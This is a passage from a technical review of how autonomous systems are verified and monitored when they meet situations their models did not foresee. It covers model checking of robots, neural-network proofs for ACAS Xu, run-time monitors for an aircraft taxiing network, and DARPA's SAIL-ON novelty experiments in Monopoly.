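Even with correct estimates, the check is weaker than the written requirement. The requirement is 20 accurate measurements in every 10 metres, but PRISM checks only the expected number. If measurements arrive at random, as the model assumes, the configuration with an expected 20.8 would make fewer than 20 in about 40% of 10-metre stretches.

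### Events outside the model

Engineers can make these checks much faster with a parametric model, as in the dressing robot. The model keeps the unknown probabilities as symbols, so a model checker can turn the property into a formula before deployment. During operation, the system only has to insert the latest estimates.

Gerasimou and Zhao describe a fruit-picking robot whose model is small enough to solve by hand. The robot reaches a good position with probability a. Its attempt to pick the fruit then fails with probability b, and after a failure it tries again from the start with probability c. The probability S that it eventually succeeds must satisfy

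S = a[(1 − b) + bcS],

which gives

S = a(1 − b)/(1 − abc).

With a = 0.9, b = 0.2 and c = 0.5, the robot succeeds about 79% of the time. If wet leaves raise b to 0.5, the formula gives 58% without any new model checking. If a hailstorm bruises all the fruit but the robot still picks it as easily as before, a, b and c do not change and the formula still gives 79%. Better estimates of these probabilities would not fix this, because the model has no state for damaged fruit.

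The underwater vehicle has the same limitation. Suppose it swims into a drifting fishing net. Its propeller keeps turning and its sensors keep working at their usual rate and accuracy, but it no longer moves forward. In the model, the vehicle still covers 10 metres every 10/s seconds, so the calculated number of measurements per 10 metres remains sufficient, although they all come from the same place. The fallback does not help, because the controller starts a new analysis only when a measurement rate changes, and so the two-second limit never begins to run. According to the latest version of the safety case, the vehicle still meets its requirements.

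Calinescu and colleagues explicitly excluded such problems from their method and assumed that the vehicle and its requirements were correct. Their safety case includes the claims that engineers have identified the relevant failure modes and that the requirements fully address them, but it leaves the support for both claims to ordinary engineering practice. The general method lets the system fill in missing parts of a model, including states, during operation, but the vehicle's controller updated only the measurement rates.

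Stopping the vehicle also relies on the assumption that its surroundings are safe to stop in. The proof shows only that the controller will choose zero speed. After an emergency stop, the vehicle waits until its sensors recover or an operator sends new instructions. If neither happens, it may wait until its battery runs out. It might also drift in a current or lie in the path of a ship.

### Attempts to go beyond a fixed model

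Mahdavi Hezavehi (2025) observes in *Methodological Considerations for Self-adaptive Systems* that sources of uncertainty can appear and disappear while a system is running. Much recent work still improves the numbers in a model that engineers have already built. Gerasimou and Zhao's new method derives initial estimates from directly observable results. For instance, if the fruit-picking robot succeeded in 80% of 200 earlier missions and took 4.75 seconds on average, the method looks for transition probabilities that would produce those results. It then uses them to predict unmeasured quantities, such as energy use. This reduces the risk of starting with a poor estimate, but it doesn't change the model's states.

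*Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), a survey, describes a framework that includes the uncertainty of learned perception when verifying the whole system. Engineers can then account for a camera system that sometimes misses obstacles, provided they can estimate how often it misses them in the conditions it will meet.

Other researchers learn the model from data. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) uses learned models to build run-time monitors that are guaranteed to converge to an ideal monitor. In experiments, these monitors were more accurate and more cautious than the alternatives. Learning can find patterns that engineers would have left out, but convergence requires data from the process being monitored. If no vehicle in the data ever met a net, the monitor has no example of how a net affects a vehicle.

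Most self-adaptive systems choose from a list of configurations that engineers wrote at design time, such as the underwater vehicle's 147. *Lifelong Robot Recomposition via Persistent Categorical Modeling* (Swanbeck and Pryor, 2026) instead describes a robot's hardware, software and behaviours by what each part needs and provides. A solver then searches for combinations that satisfy all the constraints, including ones nobody has listed. It can also identify why the current combination no longer works, find the smallest change that would restore it, and calculate the specification of a missing part. In a search-and-rescue demonstration, a robot detected that it had become unfit for its task and adopted new configurations that it had worked out itself. This is an advance in how a robot can respond to a novel situation, but the robot still has to detect the problem, and the solver can reject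 a bad combination only if the descriptions of the parts and the task include whatever makes it bad.

In telecommunications, *Resilient Radio Access Networks* (2025) distinguishes resilient systems from merely robust ones by their ability to cope with unanticipated failures. It points out that designers cannot use conventional robust design against events they cannot predict, and that systems trained on historical or synthetic data follow a philosophy opposite to resilience.

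Sifakis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks*, take a similar view of design-time analysis. Sifakis, who made the 2019 claim with two co-authors, wrote this paper with engineers at Huawei who want software agents to operate and maintain telecommunication networks. They argue that engineers cannot list every cause of risk in such an environment beforehand, and they point to emerging techniques that provide assurance at run time instead. Their agents would generate knowledge about the network and share it through a long-term memory, so in principle the agents could record a kind of fault that their designers had not listed. But Sifakis and his colleagues say that meeting essential requirements, whether during development or at run time, is still an unsolved challenge. They see simulation and testing as the only feasible way to judge whether a whole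 autonomous system is trustworthy, and they add that existing theories of testing themselves depend on models.

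## Proofs and monitors for two learned aircraft functions

For the Remote Agent and the underwater vehicle, researchers checked models and rules that engineers had written. A neural network learns its behaviour from training data, and nobody can work out that behaviour by reading its thousands of numerical weights. DO-178C, a standard for airborne software, requires developers to demonstrate that a program meets its requirements and does nothing else. They normally look for unintended functions by checking which parts of the code their tests have exercised. Cofer (2020) points out in *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* that this does not work for a network, because nothing in its source code traces back to a requirement. Engineers can instead try to prove properties of the network before flight, or let it operate under a monitor that can take over. Researchers have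 tried proofs on a collision-avoidance system and monitors on a system that steers an aircraft along a runway.

### The collision-avoidance networks

Large commercial aircraft must carry a system that warns of mid-air collisions. ACAS Xu, a newer design for unmanned aircraft, advises them which way to turn. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was a worrying size for certified aircraft hardware. They then built a prototype that replaced the table with 45 neural networks needing less than three megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove that the networks would give sensible advice.

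Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading relative to the drone's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. The system chooses a network based on the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Five possible previous advisories and nine time values make 45 networks. Each network scores five advisories, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict", a weak turn to the left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn to either side at 3 degrees per second.

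Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for a network because its inputs vary continuously, so a fault can lie between any two tested values.

### How the solver splits cases

Each network has 300 units in six layers between its inputs and outputs. A unit adds up weighted values from the previous layer and applies ReLU(x) = max(0, x). If the sum is positive, the unit is active and passes the sum on unchanged, and if it is negative, the unit is inactive and passes on zero. If someone fixed which units were active, the network would reduce to linear equations, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm, could search them for a forbidden output. However, 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive, a number with 91 digits.

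Reluplex extends the simplex method to postpone these choices. It looks for a counterexample, an input that meets the conditions of a property but leads to a forbidden output. It begins with values that may contradict some of the ReLU functions and repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases, one with a unit active and one with it inactive, only after repairing that unit five times.

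A tiny network from the paper shows why a split can settle more than one unit. It has one input x, two units, and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Suppose the property is that y never exceeds 1 when x lies between −1 and 1. Each unit on its own can reach 1, so these limits alone would allow y to reach 2. The solver therefore splits on the left-hand unit:

- If it is active, x lies between 0 and 1. Then −x is at most 0, so the other unit is inactive and y = x, which is at most 1.
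- If it is inactive, x lies between −1 and 0. Then the other unit passes on −x, and y = −x, which is again at most 1.

Neither case contains a counterexample, so the property holds for every input in the range. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the units often settled all the others.

### One property and the results for all ten

One of the properties concerns an intruder directly ahead that is flying towards the drone. Katz and colleagues defined it by these conditions:

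- The distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet.
- The intruder's direction is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead.
- Its relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, where π would mean exactly opposite headings.
- The drone flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

Under these conditions, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. Reluplex searched 42 of the networks for an input that broke this rule and found none. The search took nearly eight hours and 52,080 splits.

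This result covers every combination of values in the region, including those nobody would have thought to simulate. But the aircraft are closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they will meet in under a second. In that time, even a strong turn would move the drone only about 20 feet sideways. A network could satisfy the property and still warn too late, because the property does not cover the network's advice at greater distances. The region also excludes an intruder at a relative heading of −3.12 radians, even though headings run from −π to π and this intruder is also flying almost straight at the drone.

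The group checked ten properties, some on nearly all the networks and others on just one, for a total of 171 checks. The property held in 130 checks and failed in 36, and the other five timed out. One of those five tested whether a network would ever advise a strong turn when the vertical separation was large. This was hard to check because it covered almost the entire range of inputs.

One failure exposed a real fault in one of the networks. When the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was a weak left turn, that network should either repeat the advice or report that the drone is clear of conflict, but Reluplex found an input for which it did neither. Simulations had already shown a discrepancy between the network and the original table in this situation, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

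The other 35 failures violated a different property, which required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the intruder is distant and much slower. The group later learned that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the requirement had been stricter than necessary. A solver takes the requirement as given, so it cannot detect that a requirement is too strict or too weak.

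The proofs also do not cover errors in the five input values. If a sensor reports an intruder at ten times its true distance, a network may advise "clear of conflict" just before a collision without violating any of the properties. The inputs describe one intruder at one moment, whereas avoiding a collision depends on a series of advisories and on how both aircraft move in response. The designers of the ACAS X family optimised the advice using a mathematical model of such encounters. If an intruder manoeuvres in a way that the model treats as practically impossible, the advice may be wrong even if the network reproduces the table perfectly. Katz and colleagues did not verify that following the advice prevents collisions, and left this to later work.

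### Network verification in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have compared their verification tools in an annual competition since 2020. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that eight teams competed on 25 benchmarks. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that 11 teams entered 13 tools. The benchmarks still included the ACAS Xu networks, alongside much larger image classifiers. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, uses graphics processors to calculate limits on the values of a network's units, and splits a case into smaller ones when the limits are too loose. It handles many types of network that Reluplex could not, including transformers. Ladner and colleagues still describe the verification of neural networks as an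 open problem.

Rounding is one reason for caution, because a proof about the mathematical network may not hold for the program that runs on an aircraft. Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their safeguards against rounding errors did not guarantee a correct proof. In earlier competitions, the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another produced an accepted counterexample to it. In 2026 they required the input to satisfy its limits exactly and ran every counterexample through the same version of the same software. When an output lies extremely close to a limit, the verdict can still depend on that software, because its calculations are also rounded.

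Networks that process images raise a more basic problem, because engineers have no formula for "every image of a runway" and so cannot use a solver to check whether the network reads all such images correctly. They can specify small changes to a given image by limiting the change in each pixel. A typical benchmark therefore tests whether the network would give the same answer for every image within a small distance ε of the original. Katz and colleagues ran similar checks on an ACAS Xu network. For one encounter, they found a change of at most 0.05 in each input that altered the advice, and proved that no change of up to 0.025 would.

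### A camera that steers an aircraft

Boeing's experimental taxiing system depends on such a network, called TaxiNet. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) explains that TaxiNet uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft and the line. A controller uses both estimates to steer, and the next picture shows the aircraft's new position. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) states the requirement for a taxiing aircraft as a true cross-track error of less than 2 metres on either side. This requirement applies to the aircraft's actual position, which the network only estimates.

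In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used a program that automatically searches for conditions in which the system fails. The program found some that made the aircraft stray far from the line or leave the runway. They traced the causes and retrained the network, which removed several of the failures. The search could only try conditions that its model of the environment could represent.

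Cofer, an engineer at Collins Aerospace, worked on the problem in Assured Autonomy, a programme run by the US military research agency DARPA. His team assumed that the network might still behave unexpectedly and built an architecture that should keep the aircraft safe anyway. *Certified Control* (2021) describes the general design, called Simplex, as two controllers running in parallel, a high-performance one that may be hard to verify and a conservative one that engineers have developed carefully. The Boeing 777 similarly runs a complex controller alongside a simpler one, which is based on the control laws of the older 747 and keeps the aircraft within the limits of that design.

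In Cofer's version, TaxiNet's place is that of the untrusted component. Three monitors estimate the cross-track error by more conventional means:

- The GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's velocity over time and is normally the preferred source.
- The computer-vision monitor finds the centre line with ordinary edge and pattern detection. It takes over when GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and its estimate can reset the GPS position.
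- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations and serves when the other two are unavailable.

A selector picks the monitor with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then orders the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt. The design called for generating both programs from formal specifications, together with proofs that they were correct.

### When to switch to the fallback

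Switching when the aircraft reaches the 2-metre limit would be too late, because the aircraft needs time to stop. In a Simplex design, engineers work out a recovery region, the set of states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. The monitor has to hand control to the fallback before the system leaves that region.

A simplified calculation shows what this means for taxiing. Suppose the aircraft is drifting away from the centre line at a constant heading error θ. It travels at speed v, takes t seconds to react and brakes at a rate a. Before it stops, it covers a distance of vt + v²/2a, of which the fraction sin θ is sideways. If the measured cross-track error is c and the measurement may be wrong by up to e, stopping within the limit requires

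c + e + (vt + v²/2a) sin θ < 2 m.

Suppose the aircraft travels at 10 metres per second with a heading error of 3 degrees, a reaction time of half a second and braking of 2 metres per second squared. It covers 30 metres while stopping and drifts about 1.57 metres sideways. Even with a perfect measurement, the order to halt must come by the time the aircraft is 0.43 metres from the line. At 5 metres per second it would drift only 0.46 metres, so the order could wait until it was 1.54 metres away. This is one reason Cofer's architecture can order the aircraft to slow down before ordering a halt. Lower speed also gives the network and the monitors more time to improve their estimates.

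To test the design, Cofer's team used badly trained networks. One had learned only from morning images and ran at four in the afternoon, and another had learned only from afternoon images and ran at noon. In both demonstrations a monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that the monitoring ran in a flight simulator. Cofer does not report how many runs the team made or how often a monitor intervened needlessly. The engineers chose the light that was unfamiliar to the networks, and light does not affect a GPS receiver.

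*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) describes a related design. A detector flags images likely to make TaxiNet fail, and as a fallback, the aircraft slows down each time an image is flagged. TaxiNet resumes normal control after a safe image, but if the detections continue, the aircraft may stop. In two illustrated runs, TaxiNet alone steered the aircraft off the runway, while the detector and fallback kept it safe. These runs show that the mechanism can work, but two are too few to estimate how often it would fail. The extra checks reduced the system's rate from 33 to 25 cycles per second.

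*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) points out that the monitor, the switch and the fallback need a higher level of assurance than the network they guard, and that no failure of the network may disable the monitor. If those parts require level A, the highest, current processes still require at least level C for the network. Any image processing that the monitor shares with the network must meet the monitor's standard.

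Cofer's computer-vision monitor needs particular care because it could make the same mistake as the network. Suppose an airport repaints a runway and moves the centre line, but the old line shows through when the surface is wet. The network and the vision monitor might both follow the old line. If the vision estimate is then used to reset the GPS position, the error passes to the GPS monitor, and all the sources give the same wrong position. Cofer notes that engineers may be unable to define monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network.

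Boeing has since moved from the simulator to a real aircraft, a specially equipped Cessna Caravan. In the tests (Boeing, 2025), the aircraft received digital taxi instructions, and the people on board either carried them out manually or switched on automatic taxiing. Because a crew was present, the tests offer little evidence about unsupervised decisions. The rules for approving such functions are also unsettled. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) examine a hypothetical network that reads the centre line after landing. They warn that existing standards may be inadequate for it and that analysing the network in isolation is not enough.

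### A guarantee for familiar images

The stopping calculation needs a value for e, the possible error of the measurement. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can supply one without any knowledge of how a network works. Let X be a new image and Y the aircraft's true cross-track error when the camera took it. The method constructs a range C(X) such that

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the error rate that the engineers are willing to accept. The promise holds if the new data and the old data are exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely.

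Suppose the engineers accept an error rate of 20%. They collect nine images that the network has not trained on, each from a separate run, and measure how far its estimates were from the truth. From smallest to largest, the errors are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90 metres. If a tenth image is exchangeable with these nine, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten, so it has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight smallest. In that case it is no larger than 0.60 metres, the eighth smallest of the first nine errors. The engineers can therefore set e to 0.60 metres. If the network estimates a cross-track error of 0.8 metres, the range is 0.2 to 1.4 metres, and ranges made this way will contain the truth at least 80% of the time.

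With this e, the aircraft in the earlier example would have to slow down from 10 metres per second even if its estimated position were exactly on the line. At 5 metres per second, it could continue until its estimated distance from the line reached 0.94 metres.

Guaranteeing a lower error rate takes more data. An error rate of α requires at least 1/α − 1 examples, which is 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) has a similar condition for a monitor that learns from examples of failure. For an error rate δ, it needs more than 1/δ − 1 failures, so at least 20 for a rate of 5%. With fewer, the monitor can meet the guarantee only by sounding the alarm all the time. Images from the same run also provide less evidence than images from separate runs, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and a network that misreads one will probably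 misread the next.

Now suppose the nine images all come from morning runs, and the aircraft taxis in the late afternoon among long shadows. On five afternoon images, the errors are 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6 metres. Only one is within 0.60, so the range contained the true distance in 20% of cases instead of 80%. A new image's error is no longer equally likely to take any rank among the old ones, because afternoon errors are mostly larger. The method still returns 0.60, because it calculates e only from the old errors. At 5 metres per second and an estimate of 0.8 metres, the monitor lets the aircraft continue. If the error is 1.3 metres in the dangerous direction, the aircraft is 2.1 metres from the line and has already broken its requirement.

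If the engineers added afternoon images, the guarantee would cover the mixture. But the guarantee is an average, so like the delivery robot's overall record, it could hide poor results in one of the two conditions. For a novel situation, the engineers have no images to add. *GURU* (2026), citing work by Ovadia and colleagues, reports that a network's own estimates of uncertainty also get worse when the data change, which is when an independent check matters most.

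### Detecting that an image is unfamiliar

Engineers can also try to detect changes in the data. An out-of-distribution detector scores each image by how much it differs from the training images. In Cofer's architecture, a fourth monitor checks whether the network's input is representative of its training data, and the system uses the result to decide when it can recover from an order to slow down or halt.

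Conformal methods can limit how often a detector raises false alarms. Suppose engineers score 99 familiar images, and the detector raises an alarm whenever a new image scores higher than all of them. If the new image is exchangeable with the 99, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 100. At 25 images a second, that could still mean a false alarm every four seconds on average. To limit false alarms to an average of one every ten minutes, the engineers would need 14,999 familiar images.

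The calculation sets no such limit on missed novelties, because it describes only familiar images. A detector that responds to brightness and colour may flag a harmless new hangar but accept the wet runway with two centre lines, which looks much like any other runway. Only experiments with real novelties can show how many a detector misses. Leahy and colleagues add that neither out-of-distribution detection nor run-time monitoring is designed to identify when a model no longer reflects the system or its environment. They want methods that can distinguish a system outside its operating limits from one whose model describes those limits wrongly.

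### Combining confidence in several assumptions

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, propose to monitor the assumptions behind a proof. Their example is another underwater vehicle from the Assured Autonomy programme, which follows a pipeline on the sea floor and avoids obstacles. They had verified a model of the vehicle under six assumptions:

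- **A1.** The vehicle's actual state is one of the starting states covered by the verification.
- **A2.** The vehicle moves as the model predicts.
- **A3.** The error in the measured distance to an obstacle stays within a limit.
- **A4.** The errors in the measured distance and heading to the pipeline stay within limits.
- **A5.** The detector does not miss any obstacles.
- **A6.** The detector does not report obstacles that are not there.

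Requiring all six at every moment would be too strict. If the vehicle has detected an obstacle, A5 does not matter. If it has not, A3 and A6 do not matter. The proof therefore applies when

(no obstacle detected ∧ A1 ∧ A2 ∧ A4 ∧ A5) ∨ (obstacle detected ∧ A1 ∧ A2 ∧ A3 ∧ A4 ∧ A6).

Ruchkin and colleagues print A5 and A6 the other way round, but this version follows their explanation. For each assumption, a monitor would estimate the probability that it currently holds. Suppose the vehicle has detected no obstacle, and the estimates are 0.99 for A1, 0.95 for A2, 0.97 for A4 and 0.90 for A5. If the assumptions were independent, the probability that all four hold would be the product, about 0.82. But they may not be independent, because murky water can blur several measurements at once. If nothing is known about how they are related, the combined probability can lie anywhere from 0.81, which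 is 1 minus the sum of the four probabilities of being false, to 0.90, the lowest single estimate. The lower bound falls quickly as assumptions are added, and with 20 assumptions at 0.95 each, it is zero.

The combined figure is meant as a lower bound on the probability that the mission is safe, because a broken assumption does not always cause harm. The bound is valid only if the list of assumptions is complete and the individual estimates are accurate. An estimate learned from clear water may be wrong in murky water for the same reason that the morning images led to errors by the taxiing aircraft. The paper is a proposal without experimental results, and its authors were still working out how to combine monitors that depend on each other.

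Even so, monitoring an assumption can reveal a problem whose cause nobody has foreseen. For example, the earlier vehicle's controller could not detect the drifting net, but a monitor for A2 could have detected that the vehicle was no longer moving forward by comparing its movement with its commands. The engineers would have needed a way to measure movement without relying on the propeller's speed, but they would not have needed to anticipate nets.

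### Choosing a response

The vehicle could not use the same monitor to decide what to do next, which was Leahy and colleagues' objection in the case of the failing brakes. Ruchkin and colleagues mention that a strong current could also make A2 fail. The vehicle may need more power against a current, but more power in a net could wind the mesh around the propeller. They accept that a system must identify the cause of a failure before it can respond properly, and suggest that the separate monitors could help to locate it, but they leave this to future work.

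Simplex designs need no diagnosis if one response suits nearly every cause. For a taxiing aircraft, that response is to slow down and stop. But stopping on a runway has its own risks, just as a driverless taxi's fallback can make matters worse on the road. Cofer's requirements include minimising unnecessary stops. The fallback also has to remain possible. In simulations for *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, a drone about to land kept a path open to fly away safely, and in another scenario it slowed down until it had a safe route across a road. The drone had to change its normal behaviour to keep these options, and the simulations used a perfect monitor.

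An aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait. The second phase of Cofer's programme addressed collision avoidance with a design that paired a learned component with a baseline avoidance program and a monitor. The design was meant to keep the required separation, given certain assumptions about how other traffic behaves. If another aircraft breaks those assumptions, the monitor may detect this in time and hand control to the baseline program, but that program relies on the same assumptions.

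## Experiments that confront agents with novelty

Cofer's team chose the unfamiliar lighting for its networks, and Deep Space 1's engineers chose the faults they simulated in flight. A test comes closer to a novel situation if someone else chooses the surprise and hides it from the developers. DARPA (2019) announced a programme of such tests, SAIL-ON. In its call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), the agency complained that researchers were testing their solutions on novelties they had created themselves. It defined novelty as situations that violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment or their interactions.

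The programme ran from 2019 to 2023. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025), an overview co-written by the programme's manager, reports that ten teams designed agents and six designed the tests, with a firewall between the two groups. The tasks included Monopoly, Angry Birds, Minecraft, balancing a pole on a cart, and recognising images. Each trial began with the ordinary task. At a point unknown to the agent, the evaluators changed the rules, the objects or the physics, and the agent had to cope without going offline to retrain.

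The teams sorted novelties into eight types, which Holder and colleagues illustrate with chess. For one type, rooks and bishops swap starting positions; for another, captured pieces return to the board after a delay. By the end of the programme, each agent had to handle all eight types in three tasks and a fourth with military relevance.

### Novelty in the world and novelty to the agent

An agent may have no way of seeing that the world has changed. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, therefore treat the world, the agent's observations and its internal state as separate spaces. Sensors and their processing turn a world state w into an observation. The agent's experience E contains every world state it has encountered, whether or not it remembers them. A function D_w measures how much two world states differ for the purposes of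 the task. A state w′ is a novelty in the world if

min D_w(w, w′) > δ_w, taken over all w in E.

The state w′ is novel when even the most similar state in the agent's experience differs from it by more than the threshold δ_w. Boult and colleagues define novelty in the observations in the same way, using a measure D_o to compare what the agent would observe and a threshold δ_o. Novelty in the agent's internal state has no threshold and occurs when the agent cannot match an observation to any state it knows, or assigns the observation to a state reserved for novelties.

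The three do not always occur together. The underwater vehicle's controller received only measurement rates, so the drifting net would have been new in the world but not in the controller's observations. Boult and colleagues call this imperceptible novelty. If an agent receives an unfamiliar observation but assigns it to a familiar category, it ignores the novelty. A transmission error can make a familiar scene look new, which they call faux novelty.

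Some novelties do not matter to the task. To identify these, Boult and colleagues use regret, the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best possible action. In their example, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, using a physics simulation to plan each push. Giving the simulation a wrong value for gravity or the pole's length did not affect the agent's performance, within reasonable limits, because it still chose suitable pushes. An unexpected sideways force on the cart did affect performance, because it changed which way the agent should push.

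Other novelties can be detected only over many observations. Suppose someone loads a die so that it shows a six in a third of its rolls. Each roll still gives a result the agent has seen before. After 30 rolls, the agent can expect ten sixes instead of five, but a fair die also produces ten or more about 2% of the time. The agent has to wait for more rolls or risk a false alarm.

The definitions are more useful for analysing an experiment than for running an agent. Only someone with access to the agent's whole experience and the true measure of difference can determine that a world state is new. Boult and colleagues also warn against deciding beforehand which differences matter, since a novel state may affect the task in unpredictable ways. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (2025) merges the three spaces into one. Researchers can measure novelty there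 if the space and the measure capture the novelty of interest, but developers can't check that condition for a situation nobody has foreseen.

Researchers also disagree about whether novelty should depend on the agent. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) defines novelty as a change in the environment, because if it were defined relative to an agent's experience, two agents with different experience would never face the same novelty. Defining it by the environment makes agents easier to compare, but confidence in a particular agent depends on that agent's own experience.

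### Hidden changes to Monopoly

The Monopoly tests are an example of how the evaluators kept information secret. In Monopoly, players buy properties and charge each other rent, and the last player who is not bankrupt wins. A player who owns every property of one colour can build on them and charge much higher rent. USC Viterbi's *Want to teach an AI novelty* (2020) reports that a team from the University of Southern California and Purdue University began work on the tests in November 2019.

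*Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes the evaluation as it stood soon after a public demonstration in late 2020. One example concerns Boardwalk and Park Place, the two most expensive properties, which normally share a colour. If only Boardwalk turns lime green, its owner can build on it without acquiring anything else, and an agent that understands the game should exploit this. If both turn lime green, an agent can play on as before.

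The developers received a sample generator with novelties like these, but not the generator the evaluators used. The evaluators had a library of about 45 to 50 novelties, which is closer to a prepared list than to the unpredictable generators DARPA had said it preferred. Some entries did vary at random, for example by changing the number of dice from game to game.

An agent played a tournament against three of the evaluators' own programs. After an undisclosed number of ordinary games, a novelty appeared and remained for the rest of the tournament. The agent had to signal when it was confident that something had changed. Kejriwal and Thomas admit that the test relied on good faith, because a developer could have written an agent that looked for traces of the change in the software instead of in the game. They also released small sets of the hidden novelties from time to time, so developers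 in later rounds had seen samples from the evaluators' library.

### Scoring detection and recovery

Ordinary accuracy measures work badly in these experiments. In *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, Pinto, Renz and colleagues point out that an agent that always reports a novelty, or never does, can score 50% on one common measure without detecting anything. They instead count a trial as correctly detected only if the agent reports a novelty after the change and not before.

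Suppose the change comes at game 11 in each of five tournaments. The agent first signals a change at games 12, 13 and 15 in three of them, at game 6 in the fourth, and never in the fifth. It has correctly detected 60% of the changes and raised a false alarm in 20% of the tournaments. In the three successful tournaments, it missed one, two and four changed games before signalling, an average delay of 2.3 games.

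Pinto and colleagues assume that each trial contains exactly one lasting change and that the agents are told this. An agent outside the laboratory would also have to work out whether a change was temporary and whether another had followed it.

To score recovery, Holder and colleagues compare the agent with a baseline program that cannot adapt:

- **Novelty reaction performance** is the agent's performance after the change divided by the baseline's performance before it.
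- **Performance task improvement** is A/(A + B), where A and B are the agent's and the baseline's performance after the change.

If the baseline wins 65% of games before the change and 40% after it, and the agent wins 60% after it, the two scores are 0.92 and 0.60. The agent has nearly matched the baseline's old level and is well ahead of it in the changed game. Evaluators need both scores because a novelty can make the game easier, in which case an agent that has not adapted may appear to have recovered. They also calculate the scores separately for the first and last 10% of the games after the change, to distinguish an agent's first response from what it eventually learns.

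### What the best agents achieved

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) reports an early evaluation in which the team's agent beat those of the other teams on most measures. It won 76% of ordinary games, against 64% for the next best team. It correctly detected about 90% of the easy and medium changes to attributes such as rents, but only 32% of the medium and hard changes to the positions and colour groups of properties.

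The agent was poor at detecting the hard changes to positions and colours, but it still won 82% of its games after them. It detected 48% of the hard novelties that introduced new classes of things, but won only 29% of those games, barely more than the 25% that each of four equal players would win.

*Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023), by an overlapping team, describes a later agent that predicts the state of the board from its knowledge of the rules and treats any discrepancy as a possible novelty. Suppose a player with $500 pays the fine to leave jail, which is usually $50. The agent expects $450 to remain but observes $477. It then tries other values for the fine, finds that only $23 fits, and updates the rule before planning its next moves. The method works because the developers had made the fine adjustable.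 If the new fine were a percentage of the player's cash, a search over fixed amounts would find a different answer whenever the player's cash changed.

The evaluators tested this agent on more than 60 novelties in at least 600 tournaments of 100 games. They hid the novelties from its developers, who hid its design from them. The novelties concerned actions, interactions and relations, each at three levels of difficulty. The agent never raised a false alarm. It detected every change in eight of these nine groups and 80% of the hard changes to relations, which made up the ninth.

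Thai and colleagues explain that an agent can detect some of these changes only by taking a particular action. One example affected only a player who owned all the green properties, which are expensive to collect, so an agent that never owned them all could not observe the new rule. Missing the rule probably had little effect on the agent's results in those games, but its model of the rules could stay wrong for a whole tournament, and the error would matter as soon as it completed the set.

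The scores for recovery are harder to interpret. The agent played ordinary Monopoly in all nine groups before the novelties, yet its score ranged from 122% to 150% of the baseline's, which corresponds to winning between 79% and 98% of its games. No group's score changed by more than 11 points after the novelties. The agent clearly kept winning, but these changes are too small, compared with the earlier variation between groups, to show which types of novelty helped or hurt it.

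The team's own experiments are more informative about adaptation. The agent won 82% to 90% of games with the novelty-handling component, depending on the type of novelty, and the same planner won 68% to 76% without it. Adaptation helped, but the planner won most games even without it. Holder and colleagues likewise concluded from the programme as a whole that an agent can cope with novelty through resilience as well as adaptation, and that coping does not depend directly on accurate detection.

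Holder and colleagues describe Coltrane, a planning system published in 2025 that looks for the smallest change to its model that would explain what it observes. Its developers tested it on Monopoly and a first-person shooter. Holder and colleagues also report results from *NovPhy* (2023), a set of tests that alters the physics of Angry Birds. Agents had become better at detecting and adapting to such changes, but people still outperformed them. For language models, Holder and colleagues propose combining a model's reasoning with adaptation based on live sensor data, but they give no test results.

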